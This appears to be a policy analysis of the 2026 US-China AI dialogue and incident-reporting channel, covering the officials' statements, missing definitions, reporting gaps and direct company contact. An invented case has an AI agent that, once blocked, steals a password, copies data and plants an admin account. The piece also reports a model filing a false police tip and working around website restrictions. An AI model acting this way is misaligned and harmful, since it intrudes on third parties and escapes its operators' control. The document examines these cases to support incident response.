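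The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. China's Foreign Ministry followed on Saturday with a list that the state news agency published as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh item on the Chinese list. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the three-sentence passage on the dialogue and the channel from each document.

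| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
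| Channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House told reporters both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the U.S. formulation" and kept using "artificial intelligence" itself, in a statement quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

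The difference is mostly harmless, but an official who wanted to stay silent could use it as an excuse. In the older sense of superintelligence, which nobody intends here, there would be no "SI incidents" to report through the channel yet.

More importantly, neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was also unclear what would trigger the channel or what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, the Americans had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). That threshold would be high, and July's intrusion, the best-known AI accident of the year, might not have met it.

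The agreement is based on the premise that AI systems can cause accidents serious enough for one government to warn another. Trump accepted this premise eleven days after calling the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. The agreement leaves open whether or when AI could kill everyone, and it does nothing to slow AI development.

Neither government wanted the bilateral talks to set global rules for AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. On 28 September a foreign reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether China had adopted the narrower American approach, which focuses on safety and on alerts between particular parties. Guo answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according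 to the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

### What happened in October and November

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the "competent department" but did not name it, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

The Americans were more forthcoming. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pushed for the channel in talks the weekend before the summit, said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the dialogue had begun and would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding. He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges would partly answer Thorbecke's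 complaint that the channel is "inherently retroactive", because testers could learn from each other before anything went wrong.

The channel was still a plan. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises it as a direct line for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. "Serious" is a lower threshold than a threat to national security, and "its models" suggests that the warning would come from the model's country of origin. But this description comes from one official's speech, and Beijing has not published a matching one.

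Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails", and that Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without going into what the word meant.

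The only guardrail Bessent described afterwards concerned military AI. He told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This extends a commitment Xi and President Joe Biden made in Lima in 2024 to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The scope of the new agreement is unclear because Bessent referred in one sentence to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". A drone firing on a single truck falls under the first phrase but probably not the second. Neither phrase covers an agent like OpenAI's in July, which no army was using.

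The November dialogue took place on schedule if the leaders' own conversation counts as one. The reports from Shenzhen mention no separate session in which officials or engineers worked through test methods or the rules of the channel. The phrase "next exchange" implies an earlier one, presumably the pre-summit talks in September, where the two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called those exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

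### No published owner, definition or duty

Bessent has spoken for the channel on the American side, but neither government has said publicly which office will answer it. The choice matters because the Americans would hesitate to send details of a flaw to China's state security ministry, which does its own hacking. The Cyberspace Administration knows the companies better and could be easier to talk to.

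The Treasury is also an awkward choice to run the channel because Bessent negotiates tariffs. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips and export controls remained open. Thorbecke wanted safety kept separate from the economic contest. When one minister handles both, a Chinese official who receives a warning about an AI agent may wonder whether it is connected to the next round of tariff talks.

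For comparison, governments wrote a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and the United States and China both belong to it. The treaty defines which accidents must be reported, roughly those releasing radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for safety abroad. The country where the accident happened must notify others at once, and the treaty lists what to tell them, including the time, place and nature of the accident. Each country must also name a point of contact. The agreement on AI has none of these provisions yet, at least in public.

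A treaty on AI accidents would also be harder to enforce than one on nuclear accidents. A Swedish power station detected the fallout from Chernobyl two days after the explosion, before Moscow had told anyone abroad. But an AI agent that breaks into a computer may leave no sign that anyone outside the company would recognise.

### An invented case

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou uses an AI agent, built on an open-weight Chinese model, to compare freight prices. One Friday, a small freight broker in Tacoma, Washington, blocks the agent from its website. Without being told to by anyone at the start-up, the agent finds an employee's password in code that a web designer left on a public site, logs in, copies the price list and creates an administrator account so that it can return on Monday.

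| Step | Who would have to act | Does a published rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the intrusion | The broker or the start-up | No, although Chinese guidelines recommend that developers get better at noticing |
| Identify the source | The broker's security firm and a cloud provider | No |
| Tell a government | The broker in the United States, the start-up in China | Partly, under general rules on cyber incidents |
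| Tell the other government | Whichever government finds out first | No |
| Reply | The government that receives the message | No |
| Stop the agent | The start-up, on its own or under orders | Partly, under Chinese law |

The broker has a dozen employees and a contractor who maintains its computers one day a week. The contractor may notice an unfamiliar administrator account but could assume a colleague created it. The start-up could find the intrusion in its logs if it keeps them and someone reads them.

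Large companies also miss AI incidents. In July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic said in findings published on 9 October that Claude had also taken unintended actions on other real websites, and that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

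Anthropic is one of the best-equipped developers in the world, the police were in the same country, and no rivalry between governments stood in the way. If the start-up takes 60 days to notice, investigators take three days to trace the agent, and the governments take a week to pass the message, the process lasts 70 days. Even a perfect hotline would save only the week spent passing the message, a tenth of the total.

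Tracing the agent could easily take longer than three days. The broker's records show the address of a rented server in Singapore. The cloud provider knows who pays for it but may want a formal complaint or a court order before telling anyone. The customer's name would identify the start-up but not the model the agent ran on. In the Tencent case, volunteers traced the agents to roughly the right company, but some of the agents called themselves Claude.

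Investigators would also have trouble telling an accident from espionage. Like this agent, a spy would probably use a stolen password, copy files and leave a way back in. American officials may well assume it was espionage. In the CNBC interview, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said they were being used in cyberattacks, as AsiaOne reports. The most useful first message through the channel might therefore be a question about whether the other side knows whose agent it is.

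The rules on reporting incidents to a government have gaps. A company listed on an American stock exchange must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but the broker is a private firm, and it lost only a price list. Since November 2025, China has required companies to report serious cyber incidents within hours. The drafters presumably had harm to China in mind, so the start-up could reasonably conclude that the theft of a price list in Tacoma doesn't count. If neither firm reports the incident, neither government will have any information about it to send through the channel.

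If Beijing does find out, perhaps because an engineer at the start-up reports it, no published rule obliges it to tell Washington. It might prefer to shut the agent down quietly, because a warning would embarrass a Chinese company, expose the company to a lawsuit and confirm what Bessent says about Chinese models. Washington would have similar reasons for silence if an American agent had broken into a firm in Hangzhou. The best reason to disclose an incident is that the other side may find out anyway, and would then trust the next explanation less.

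### What the balloon affair adds

A government can also decline to answer. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The Pentagon considered it a spy balloon, while Beijing said it was a weather balloon blown off course. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing refused. China's defence ministry later said that the Americans had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue because they had used force.

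The two militaries had had a telephone link since 2008, but Chinese leaders did not want to take a call that would have looked like accepting what the Americans had just done. In the Tacoma case, Beijing would be more likely to answer if Washington called before it announced criminal charges or had the server seized. But the start-up would then have time to delete its logs, so American investigators would probably want to seize the server before any call. The two governments could settle this in advance, for instance by promising to preserve evidence as soon as either raises an incident.

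China's government had to answer for the balloon, but it could blame an AI agent on a careless start-up and take credit for stopping it, which would make the incident easier to admit. A government caught hacking could also use this excuse falsely, by claiming that a company's agent had gone astray.

If Beijing does answer, it can order the start-up to switch off the agent that afternoon, which Washington cannot do. Washington can ask Singapore or the cloud provider for help, warn other freight brokers, or impose sanctions that take months to prepare. The developer of the open-weight model can do very little. If the agent has already copied itself onto other machines, defenders will also need a list of the addresses, passwords and account names it used. With that list, a hundred other brokers could check their systems in a day.

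### Direct contact between companies

Thorbecke's alternative would skip most of these steps. The broker's security firm would write to the start-up, an engineer would look at the logs, and the agent might be shut down by the evening. Tencent's engineers fixed the WeChat flaws after a direct message of this kind. Engineers can also exchange details that would lose their meaning if diplomats relayed them.

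This works best when the company at fault is easy to find and wants to help. A start-up that fears a lawsuit may not reply, and the broker cannot force it to. The official channel is more useful in that case and when someone suspects a state is behind the intrusion.

Secrecy is the hardest obstacle to direct contact. Labs don't want to reveal what their agents can do, and an American company that tells a Chinese one about a software flaw should expect Chinese officials to learn of it under the two-day reporting rule. Since 2023 China's counter-espionage law has covered documents and data related to national security and interests, a phrase broad enough to make a Chinese engineer hesitate before sending a log file to an American company.

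Export controls can hinder communication even when both sides want to talk. American law may treat a technical explanation to a foreigner as an export, although it mostly exempts published information. In 2019 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association whose members warn each other about cyberattacks, suspended Huawei because of new American export rules. The suspension made it harder for engineers responsible for equipment used around the world to exchange warnings. Publishing an incident report avoids much of the legal problem, but it informs criminals and takes longer than a phone call.

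Antitrust law complicates a joint slowdown, but it is less of an obstacle to labs warning each other that an agent has broken into someone's server. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Labs should be able to tell each other what their agents did, as long as they don't discuss prices or release dates.

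The governments could make direct contact easier without running it. They could state that a factual warning about an AI incident does not break their export or secrecy rules, and limit the penalties for a company that promptly reports its own accident. Since the 1970s, pilots in the United States who report their own unintentional mistakes to a programme run by NASA have usually been able to avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, and their reports have helped others avoid the same mistakes. A similar promise might persuade the start-up in Hangzhou to disclose its agent's actions before anyone in Tacoma notices them.

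The two governments will also need to practise using the official channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow have long exchanged test messages every hour, so that each side knows someone is at the other end. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could use that meeting to name an office on each side and have the two offices work through a case like the one in Tacoma. Neither country would have to slow its AI development or give up any chips to do this.
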